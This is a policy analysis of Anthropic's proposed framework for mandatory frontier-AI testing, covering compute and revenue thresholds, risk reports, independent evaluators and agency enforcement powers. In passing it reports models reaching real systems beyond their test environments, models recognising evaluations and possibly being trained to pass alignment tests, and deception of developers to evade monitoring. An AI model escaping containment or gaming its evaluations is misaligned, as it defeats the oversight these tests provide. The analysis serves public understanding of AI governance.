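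A single flaw can matter to many countries at once because they run the same software. In its May update, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found such a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and had built a working exploit for it. An attacker could have forged the certificates that prove a website's identity and run a fake bank or email site that looked genuine to visitors.

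wolfSSL already had a fix by the time of the update. The flaw also has an entry in the CVE list, the standard public register of software vulnerabilities, so outsiders can confirm that it existed. Anthropic had not yet published its full technical analysis when it announced the finding.

"Beyond doubt" is still too strong if Amodei means that AI models can already shift the balance of power between countries. When he wrote the essay, the main independent evidence was a set of attacks on small simulated networks that nobody was defending. A state's networks have staff who respond to intruders, and a state that loses one system usually has others. Mythos Preview did establish that an AI model can do work for which governments previously needed scarce experts, at a price many of them could afford.

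### From hacking to biology and autonomy

The way Mythos Preview acquired its skills gives some support to Amodei's forecast. In March, Anthropic's researchers described their best model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later they announced a model that could do both, though they hadn't trained it specifically for either. If a dangerous ability can appear as a by-product of general progress, a developer may not predict the next one. That is a good reason to test models for biological risks before any sign of harm appears.

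Biology may not move at the same speed. For the type of software flaw that Anthropic mostly studied, a standard tool separates real findings from false ones almost perfectly, and the model can try again thousands of times at little cost. Biological experiments require materials, equipment and practical skill, and results can take days or weeks.

Amodei's warning that attackers have the advantage in biology is about how bad the danger would be, not how soon it will arrive. That advantage also makes the response to Mythos Preview a poor model for biology. Project Glasswing made sense because a company can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers. A vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute, so a few months' head start would achieve much less. The case for acting early is therefore stronger in biology, even though the evidence of present danger is weaker. Anthropic's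 biology restrictions on Fable 5 follow the same reasoning.

Mythos Preview's attacks on AISI's test network are not evidence of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. AISI says the model carried out the attacks "autonomously", meaning that it needed no step-by-step help. The testers had told it to attack and given it access to the network.

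More relevant incidents came after the essay. Martin reported that models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. The incidents show that four leading developers' models could get beyond the systems they were supposed to be tested on, but not that the models had goals of their own. Compulsory testing would mean many more such evaluations, so testers would need better containment.

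## Which companies and risks the rules would cover

In the essay, Amodei asks for mandatory testing of models "above a threshold of compute" but gives no number. The number is in the Advanced AI Framework, where Anthropic combines it with a financial test. A company becomes a "covered developer" only if it meets both conditions:

- it develops AI models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train; and
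- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI (adjusted for inflation), or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A small company with a very large model therefore escapes the rules, and so does a rich company that trains only small ones.

### Estimating training compute

The standard estimate for a language model is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets) and D is the number of tokens the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it.

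For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same training data comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ and is above it. Meta released models of roughly both sizes in 2024. With 15 trillion tokens, the dividing line is at about 111 billion parameters.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards N. V3, the model on which the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The formula also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which can take a lot of computing power. The framework does not specify whether that counts, so a developer near the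 threshold could argue that it is exempt.

Many start-ups can afford to cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the rules exclude small companies mainly through the financial test. If a chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second runs at 40% of its peak speed, 10²⁵ operations take about seven million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that costs $14 million to $21 million, before salaries and failed experiments.

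### Which companies qualify

Anthropic passes the financial test, since the run-rate revenue it reported in May is more than ninety times the minimum. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI both expect revenue in the billions, according to CSIS. Google and Meta qualify on spending, because their research budgets run to tens of billions of dollars a year. It is hard to decide how much of their revenue is "AI-derived", because most of it comes from advertising and the framework does not define the term.

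These are the only five companies that currently meet both conditions, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* gives the same five but lists Meta as uncertain, although Meta's larger 2024 model was already over the compute threshold. The full list is probably longer, because Amazon and Microsoft also train large models and would pass the financial test, as would Chinese groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

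David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, warned in October that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him asking whether 10²⁵ FLOP is still the frontier. He has a point about compute, since a start-up can now afford to exceed that threshold. But to be covered under the framework, it would also need $500 million in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget, and few start-ups have either.

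His warning is more plausible for successful software companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a company with $600 million in AI revenue takes an open model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and customises it for a few thousand dollars. The framework does not settle whether that company has "developed" a model above the threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered customised models only if the extra training took at least 10²⁵ FLOP and cost at least $10 million.

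### How the thresholds compare with existing law

| Rules | Training compute | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research and development |
| California, SB 53 (heaviest duties) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in total revenue |
| EU AI Act, basic duties | At least 10²³ FLOP | None |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | At least 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European AI Office | None |

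Anthropic's framework uses the EU's compute threshold for the strictest duties but adds a financial test that the EU does not have. It covers smaller models than California's law does and, unlike that law, also covers a company that spends heavily but has nothing to sell yet.

The tenfold difference in compute affects how many models are covered. As of May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS infers that only xAI and OpenAI meet California's test. But most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so these counts can easily miss the newest models, and a regulator would need the power to demand the figures.

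### The four risks

Anthropic chose risks whose harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and which frontier AI could plausibly cause soon. The framework names them without defining them in detail, and Anthropic's summary page gives a short explanation of each:

- Biological weapons: AI could make it much easier and cheaper to develop dangerous viruses, using the same abilities that speed up drug discovery.
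- Offensive cyber operations: AI can find serious software flaws on a large scale, which puts hospitals and power grids at risk.
- Loss of control: people may find it much harder to control AI systems that act outside their developers' control.
- Automated research and development: AI that does research could speed up or worsen the other three risks.

Automated research is the hardest of the four risks to test for because it is not a harm in itself. Anthropic is also inconsistent about its scope. The summary page refers to automated research on AI, while the framework refers to research "in key domains", which could include virology or weapons engineering. The wider scope makes more sense if the rules are meant to cover anything that amplifies the other risks, but it would be harder to enforce.

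Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are missing from the list. The American state bills that CSIS compared all include them, and so did Anthropic's previous proposal, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Anthropic does not explain the change. The reason may be that pathogens, unlike chemicals, can spread by themselves, but a chemical attack could still kill enough people to count as catastrophic under California law. The EU's code of practice covers more risks than any of the state bills, adding large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

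Anthropic defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a company's handling of a covered model will "materially contribute" to significant death, injury or damage, so the model need not be the sole cause. Handling includes storage as well as use, so a poorly protected model can count as a risk before it is released. Anthropic does not quantify "significant" in the definition, but in a footnote it recommends following California's definition, which sets thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

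### What developers must publish and report

| Document | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No fixed date for the first version or for updates | The public |
| System card | On general release of a model that is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, in any of the four areas | The public |
| Risk report | At least every six months | The public |
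| Certificate of compliance | Every year | The Agency |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | The Agency |

The safety framework describes how a company tests for each risk and decides whether to release a model, and it names the executive responsible. The company must follow the framework and certify each year that it has. Material misstatements in the certificate carry civil penalties.

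Unlike a system card, which covers one model, a risk report covers the whole company. It must estimate how much danger remains in each of the four areas after safeguards, and it must include models used only internally if they are substantially riskier than the ones the company sells. Anthropic's standard is that a member of the public should be able to reach much the same conclusion from the report as someone with full access. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they indicate what kind of material they removed. The heavy redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggest that this standard will be hard to meet. An independent evaluator would read the full version and judge whether the redactions were justified.

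The system-card rule applies when a company releases a model for "general access". Read literally, it would not have required a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Amodei's main example, because Anthropic did not release the model that way. The next risk report would have covered it, but possibly months later. Elsewhere in the framework, Anthropic says the duty applies whenever a company releases a covered model. Legislators could close the gap by adopting that broader wording.

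Six months between risk reports is also a long time at the current pace. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will roughly triple in that time. Anthropic concedes that it may need to shorten the interval.

A "critical safety incident", which a company must report to the Agency, is any of the following:

- someone steals a covered model's weights, or tampers with them maliciously;
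- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a company loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers an injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

This list leaves out most near misses. If a company's model reached real systems during a security test, as happened over the summer, the company would not have to report it unless someone was hurt or the model had deceived its developer. Yet a regulator could learn the most from such incidents before a disaster. Aviation, the industry Amodei takes as his template, collects reports largely to learn from accidents that almost happened.

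Anthropic's framework is weaker than current state law in one respect, because it gives companies 15 days to report incidents and sets no shorter deadline for emergencies. A stolen model could do a great deal of damage in that time, although Amodei does write in the essay that companies must report incidents "promptly". California and Illinois also normally allow 15 days, but CSIS notes that they shorten this to 24 hours when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU's code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

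### Security duties

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Anthropic would therefore require covered developers to protect their whole development environment, including weights, training computers and the access they give to partners, against outside attackers and their own staff. Developers would describe these measures publicly in general terms and give the Agency the details on request. They would also have to attack their own defences regularly and tell the Agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. Evaluators and other outsiders with privileged access would need comparable security measures.

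These security duties are new in Anthropic's proposals. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals and was surprised that Anthropic's earlier transparency plan was the only one with no security measures. The framework requires security "scaled to the consequences of compromise" but names no technical standard, so people could dispute whether a company must be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised most of the draft bill but praised its security provisions.

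The proposed rules have separate provisions for distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a better model's answers. Ordinary security does not stop this because the company never accesses the better model's weights. Covered developers would watch for attempts and have a channel for reporting them to the Agency and to each other.

### Cheaper training and new competitors

Anthropic admits that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense. The compute threshold could become obsolete quickly. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years, and any later model with the same ability would be exempt. Distillation can shorten that time further.

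Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The EU addresses this by letting its AI Office designate a model below the threshold. Anthropic proposes that the Agency review the criteria at least once a year, but does not make clear whether the Agency could change them itself or would need Congress to do so.

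A capability threshold also has a practical problem, because someone must test a model to find out whether the testing rules apply to it. A short screening test for every model above some low level of compute would solve this, but it would burden many small developers, and Anthropic wants to avoid that.

Changing the compute threshold would not bring in small companies, because the financial test would still exclude them. A start-up that had no sales and spent $900 million a year on research could train a model well above 10²⁵ FLOP without having to give the Agency any documents. This exemption is wider than the one Anthropic suggested earlier. *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a revenue cut-off of around $100 million, a fifth of the present figure, and an alternative test that counted capital spending as well as research. The exemption is reasonable as long as dangerous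 models cost billions to develop, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's own prediction that they will get cheaper.

### Foreign and openly released models

The framework has no separate rule for foreign developers. Its definition of a covered developer does not mention nationality, so a Chinese company that met both conditions would apparently qualify. Anthropic's earlier proposal more clearly covered companies based anywhere, provided they operated in a place that had adopted the rules. In either case, the Agency could put pressure on a foreign company that sells in the United States but would have little power over one that does not.

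The framework also has no specific rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The general rules would apply to these models but fit them badly. A company would have to guard its weights against theft but could apparently still give them away, since the incident rule covers only "unauthorized" copying. If the Agency later found the model dangerous, it could order the developer to restrict access, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. Testing an open model is therefore of much use only before release, but the framework requires outside reviews on a regular schedule, not before each release.

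Open-weight models became a more prominent issue in July, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). US officials considered restrictions, and dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter opposing them. The signatories admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. They argued that defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and that a ban is the wrong remedy.

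Amodei did not sign the letter. In a post published by Anthropic, he too opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, because criminals would ignore it. He wanted mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Nothing in the framework states this as clearly. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more, again citing biology as a field where attackers are likely to have the advantage.

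He also accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China as well. But no American statute can make China participate, and he proposes in the June essay to deny China the chips it needs for frontier AI, which gives Beijing little reason to cooperate.

The second part of Anthropic's framework proposes fallback measures that work no matter who built the model. Anthropic expects AI hacking abilities to spread well beyond the few companies covered by the first part, so it wants the national cybersecurity agency to have enough money to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, each within a week. On biology, it would require DNA manufacturers to check the sequences customers order and verify customers who order dangerous ones. It also wants a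 stockpile of reusable respirators for essential workers.

Anthropic offers only possible directions for addressing loss of control and automated research, such as systems for detecting and shutting down AI that has escaped its developer's control. The framework would do little if either danger came from a foreign or openly released model.

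## How independent testing would work

Under the Advanced AI Framework, covered developers would test their own models and an outsider would check the results. Anthropic writes that "self-assessment is not enough", but admits that there is no mature field of independent evaluators yet. Developers would have six months after a law's enactment to find an evaluator.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer tests its models for the four risks and writes a risk report at least every six months.
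2. It engages at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The people doing the review must also be free of major conflicts of interest.
3. The evaluator gets the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions about the models, their safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe.
4. The evaluator publishes a review of the latest risk report. The review covers whether the report gives enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, whether the redactions were justified, and where the evaluator disagrees, especially about the overall level of risk.

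Evaluators would have to keep secrets such as a model's architecture or cost. They could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the company treated them.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes between checking how a developer reached its conclusions, which it calls confirmation, and retesting the model by independent methods. The framework is closer to confirmation. Evaluators must "examine" the models and give their own view of the risks, but they publish a review of the company's report, and the framework sets no minimum amount of new testing. Amodei promises more in the essay, where he calls for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party".

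### Trial runs at Anthropic

METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before June, under headings that closely match those in the framework, so its reviews are a good preview of what the law would produce.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

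METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several flaws in the survey. The most sceptical answer available was "<50% chance", which covers any probability from zero to almost a half. Five employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so.

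METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The outside review was useful because few readers of the public report could have spotted the problems with the survey. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, a power the framework would take away, but it did not do so or redact anything.

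Access to the unredacted report mattered more in the next review. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the unredacted version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

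### Would every model be tested before release?

| | Amodei's essay | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A "qualified third party" | The developer, with an evaluator examining the models and the company's account of them |
| When | "Pre-release", in the closing section; no timing in the proposal itself | "Regularly", starting within six months of enactment |
| What triggers a review | A model above the compute threshold | No stated trigger; each review covers the latest risk report |

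The framework would not require an independent test of every model before release. The company itself writes the system card that accompanies a more capable model. The evaluator might not examine the model until the next review, and the framework does not define how often "regularly" scheduled reviews must happen.

A model released just after one risk report might not be covered by another for six months. METR's review of the February report took nine weeks from its official start to publication. At that pace, the public could wait about eight months for an independent verdict on a new model. If the recent trend continued, the time horizon of the best models would more than quadruple over that period. METR's review was already out of date when it came out on 8 May. It covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had announced the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier.

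Under the framework, a model could have millions of users before an outsider examined it, which weakens Amodei's comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design. With AI, the state would have to withdraw a model after its release instead of preventing the release, and withdrawal would not undo an attack that somebody had already carried out with the model.

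Regular reviews have some advantages over tests tied to release, though. Loss of control and automated research can become dangerous inside a company before it releases anything, so a test tied to release would come too late. Developers also update their models often, and a full review each time would be slow and expensive. Finally, regular reviews can draw on evidence from public use, which an evaluator working before release would lack. In its March review of a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident.

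Legislators could combine the two approaches. The changes that require a company to publish a new system card could also trigger a short outside test before release, and full reviews would continue every six months. The framework would then match what Amodei asked for in his July post.

OpenAI made nearly the opposite trade-off in a blueprint it published eight days before Amodei's essay. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the US government would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had the capacity. But the government could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. Anthropic's proposal includes a power to act on test results but does not guarantee testing before release.

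Voluntary testing does not guarantee that government testers see every model. Anthropic wrote on its summary page for the framework that it already submitted its systems to American and British government testers before deployment. Three months later it declined to let the British institute test its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The framework would still allow such a refusal, because a developer needs only one qualified evaluator and can choose a private one.

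### Government or private testers

Amodei leaves open whether a government agency or private organisations would do the testing. The government would authorise and inspect the private organisations, which he calls a "regulatory markets" approach. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed such markets in 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. They developed the idea further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), after Clark had co-founded Anthropic.

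In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and can withdraw a licence. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Their scheme also addresses Amodei's Hayekian worry that regulators know too little, because private regulators would have a commercial reason to gather the knowledge.

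A market of this kind works best when the government can measure outcomes. For example, it could compare two regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes. If two regulators oversaw biological risk, years without a catastrophe might mean that both were good or that both were lucky, so the government would have to judge their methods instead. That would take much of the expertise the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

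Amodei proposes a more modest role for private organisations, which would evaluate models against set standards but not write the rules. The framework is more tentative and only suggests "exploring" a licensing system.

Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, doubts that a private market is necessary. Governments use outside assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. She thinks government testing could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also recommends starting with government testing and giving work to approved private assessors only as a healthy market develops. Anthropic would start with private evaluators and let a government body "eventually supplement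 or even substitute for" them.

METR's work suggests how many people a government tester would need. Its autumn assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If each of the four risks took as much work, two reviews a year at five companies would come to

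2.5 × 11 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 1,100 person-weeks

or a little over 20 specialists working all year. This is only a rough guide, because biological tests may need laboratories and a tester with legal duties would probably dig deeper. But the number is small enough for a single agency.

The American agency that might do the testing is struggling. It is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It lost two directors in 2026, one within days of being hired, and has no permanent replacement. It has also stopped publishing its research on models. Former officials said that the White House had asked the agency's staff to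 report informally to a White House office, which led critics to fear that politics would influence the findings.

A government tester therefore needs protection from politicians as well as from industry. Money alone would not provide it. A draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year, ten times the present amount. Khan expects that with that much funding, the main difficulty would be the cost of specialists, whom AI companies can pay far more. The government does have some advantages. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the two institutes with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

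As a middle course, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and one run by the non-profit MITRE. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. The proposal concerns the classified cyber assessments under Trump's June executive order, but the same centres could serve as evaluators under a law like the one Anthropic proposes.

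### Keeping evaluators independent

If a company chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Khan calls this the standard problem of auditor independence and mentions rotation and independent selection as the usual remedies. Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for whoever will ask the least of them. It would require evaluators to certify their independence, but most of its other remedies are only options:

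| Remedy | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or government funding | No single developer could reward a friendly evaluator | Developers could still resist paying enough into the pool |
| Public ratings of evaluators | A lenient evaluator would lose its reputation | The Agency must be able to recognise good work |
| Random assignment | A developer could not choose its evaluator | It needs several qualified evaluators for each risk |
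| Cooling-off periods | Staff could not go straight from reviewing a company to working for it | They make scarce specialists harder to recruit |

Random assignment is the strongest of these, because evaluators could no longer win business by being lenient. Anthropic would use it mainly for "high-stakes cases", but there are so few developers that nearly every case is high-stakes.

The shortage of evaluators is a serious obstacle. METR says in its May review that it lacks expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as two others that the company works with. Choosing an evaluator at random makes little difference if only one organisation can assess a given risk. Cooling-off periods make the shortage worse, since many people who can test frontier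 models learned how at the companies that build them.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Gyges still rejects METR as a check on the company in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR's staff might fail a test that strict. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will.

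The last complaint is about Anthropic's voluntary decision in September to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. A law would make it much harder for a company to deny evaluators access. But the framework's ban on "major conflicts of interest" is vague. Congress could borrow more exact rules from financial auditing, including rules on personal relationships, but applying those rules strictly would disqualify many of the few available experts.

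Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, suggests that evaluators also publish the evidence and methods behind their verdicts. Other scientists could then judge the work, and a company would gain less from choosing a friendly evaluator. Her proposal would expose her own employer, METR, to more scrutiny. The obstacle is confidentiality. Anthropic heavily redacted the autumn assessment, and told METR it did so to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a legitimate reason, but it leaves the public to trust the evaluator's verdict without seeing all the evidence.

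Evaluators with deep access also become targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used for paid access to public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. It found no sign that they had reached sensitive information and treated both incidents as near misses. The framework's security requirements for evaluators are therefore sensible, but they add to the cost of setting up a new evaluator.

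### What current tests can measure

Khan argues that the main parts of OpenAI's blueprint depend on testing methods and assessors that don't yet exist. She wrote her critique before analysing Anthropic's framework, but the objection applies to both. She says there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, or even to test for cyber and biological risks. She expects it to take years to develop the methods and assessors, while Anthropic would give companies six months to find an evaluator. Because whoever writes the tests also decides in practice what counts as dangerous, she wants a public body to have the final say over the tests.

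Cyber tests are the most advanced because their results are simple to check, but they become too easy as models improve. Zero Energy, the British institute's better-defended test network, is already too easy to show which of OpenAI's newest models is more capable. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". When tests can no longer measure a model's abilities, a company may have to rely on opinion, as Anthropic did when it surveyed 16 employees.

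The American centre's partnerships have produced some new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one of them, DualChem, which Scale AI released in October to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. However, the framework's four risks do not include chemical weapons.

Loss of control is harder to test for, because testers need to learn how a model would behave when nobody is checking. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so their good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

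METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results for Opus 4.6. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, could not get meaningful results because the model was too aware of being evaluated, according to the forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*. Cotra adds that training may have taught models to do well on the published alignment tests. She thinks evaluators should focus for now on producing evidence, since companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify.

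For at least two of the four risks, an independent review in 2026 would be an informed opinion rather than a test result. That is still useful, as METR's criticism of the survey shows, but it is a weak basis for stopping a release. The framework also lists the findings that would allow the Agency to act, such as a significant risk of catastrophe or an evaluator with too little access, but it has no rule for a well-run evaluation that leaves it unclear whether a model is safe.

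## The government's power to block a model

Amodei wants the government to have the power to decide what happens when an evaluator reports that a model is dangerous, but neither he nor Anthropic names the body that would use this power or asks for a new one. In the essay, he proposes to model AI regulation on "agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration", and he later gives the FAA as an example of a government body that could do the testing. In its framework, Anthropic writes only of "a government agency", which it then calls "the Agency". Congress could create a new regulator or give the work to an existing department.

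CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious candidate to hold the power to block a model, but it is not a regulator. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that the centre works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government rather than as an independent evaluator.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the centre would fit well beside the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It would also answer to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. The FAA is also part of a department, but its administrator has a five-year term, which can outlast a presidency. Anthropic proposes no rule on who would appoint the Agency's head or for how long. The appointment rules could do as much to keep politics out of the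 Agency's decisions as any safeguard in the framework.

### Penalties under any version of the law

Anthropic recommends some enforcement rules regardless of what else lawmakers decide. The rules would prohibit companies from making intentionally false or misleading statements about their evaluations, disclosures or compliance. The Agency could seek civil penalties from a company that failed to carry out a required evaluation, publish a safety framework or report an incident. Employees and contractors would have an anonymous channel for raising concerns. Companies could not retaliate against people who reported concerns to the authorities in good faith, or use contracts to prevent such reports.

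Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, but Anthropic doesn't suggest a percentage. A penalty of 1% would have cost Anthropic about $470 million, based on the revenue it reported in May. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The list of punishable failures also omits risk reports and system cards. A company that published a false risk report would break the rule on misleading statements, but one that published no report would face a clear penalty only if lawmakers also adopted the optional powers.

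### Grounds for action and remedies

Those optional powers are the means to "block or deter" dangerous models. Anthropic offers a set of options that lawmakers could combine as they liked, and adds that they could start with a lighter version and strengthen it later. The Agency would read the system cards, risk reports and independent reviews, and could act in any of these situations:

- the company has not completed or published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation;
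- the evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the company's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The mildest remedy is a fine for deploying a model with inadequately controlled risks. The Agency could also seek to bar the company from releasing more covered models until it fixed the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on the use of models already on the market.

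Anthropic does not define "significant" risk, although a company's next release may depend on whether a risk is called significant. Evaluators would know this and might soften their conclusions. Developers would have an even stronger reason to soften their own risk assessments, because the Agency could act on them, and a candid report could hurt a company more than an evasive one.

Read literally, the words "as deployed" limit a finding of danger to models already in use. The Agency could then stop a new model only because of an earlier violation, such as a missing report or a dangerous model the company was already running. In the essay, Amodei wants unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", but the framework's wording fits "reversed" much better. To let the Agency block a dangerous model's first release, lawmakers would have to extend the rule to planned deployments.

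A company can deploy a model internally, however, and its risk reports must cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore overstates the problem in *AI #173* (2026) when he complains that the proposals "entirely ignore" internal development and deployment. But he is right about development, since none of the remedies would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

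### Safeguards against misuse

Anthropic lists several ways to keep the Agency from abusing its power:

- Court enforcement: the Agency could not impose a remedy itself and would have to sue for it.
- Cabined discretion: the Agency could act only on the listed violations, and not on its own assessment of the risk.
- Equal treatment: the Agency would hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards and ignore anything unrelated to their capabilities and evaluation record.
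- Expedited review: a developer could quickly challenge a remedy in court.

Cabined (confined) discretion would change the regime the most. If a qualified evaluator with enough time and access concluded that a model was not dangerous, and the company agreed, the Agency could do nothing under this law, even if its own scientists were certain that the model was dangerous.

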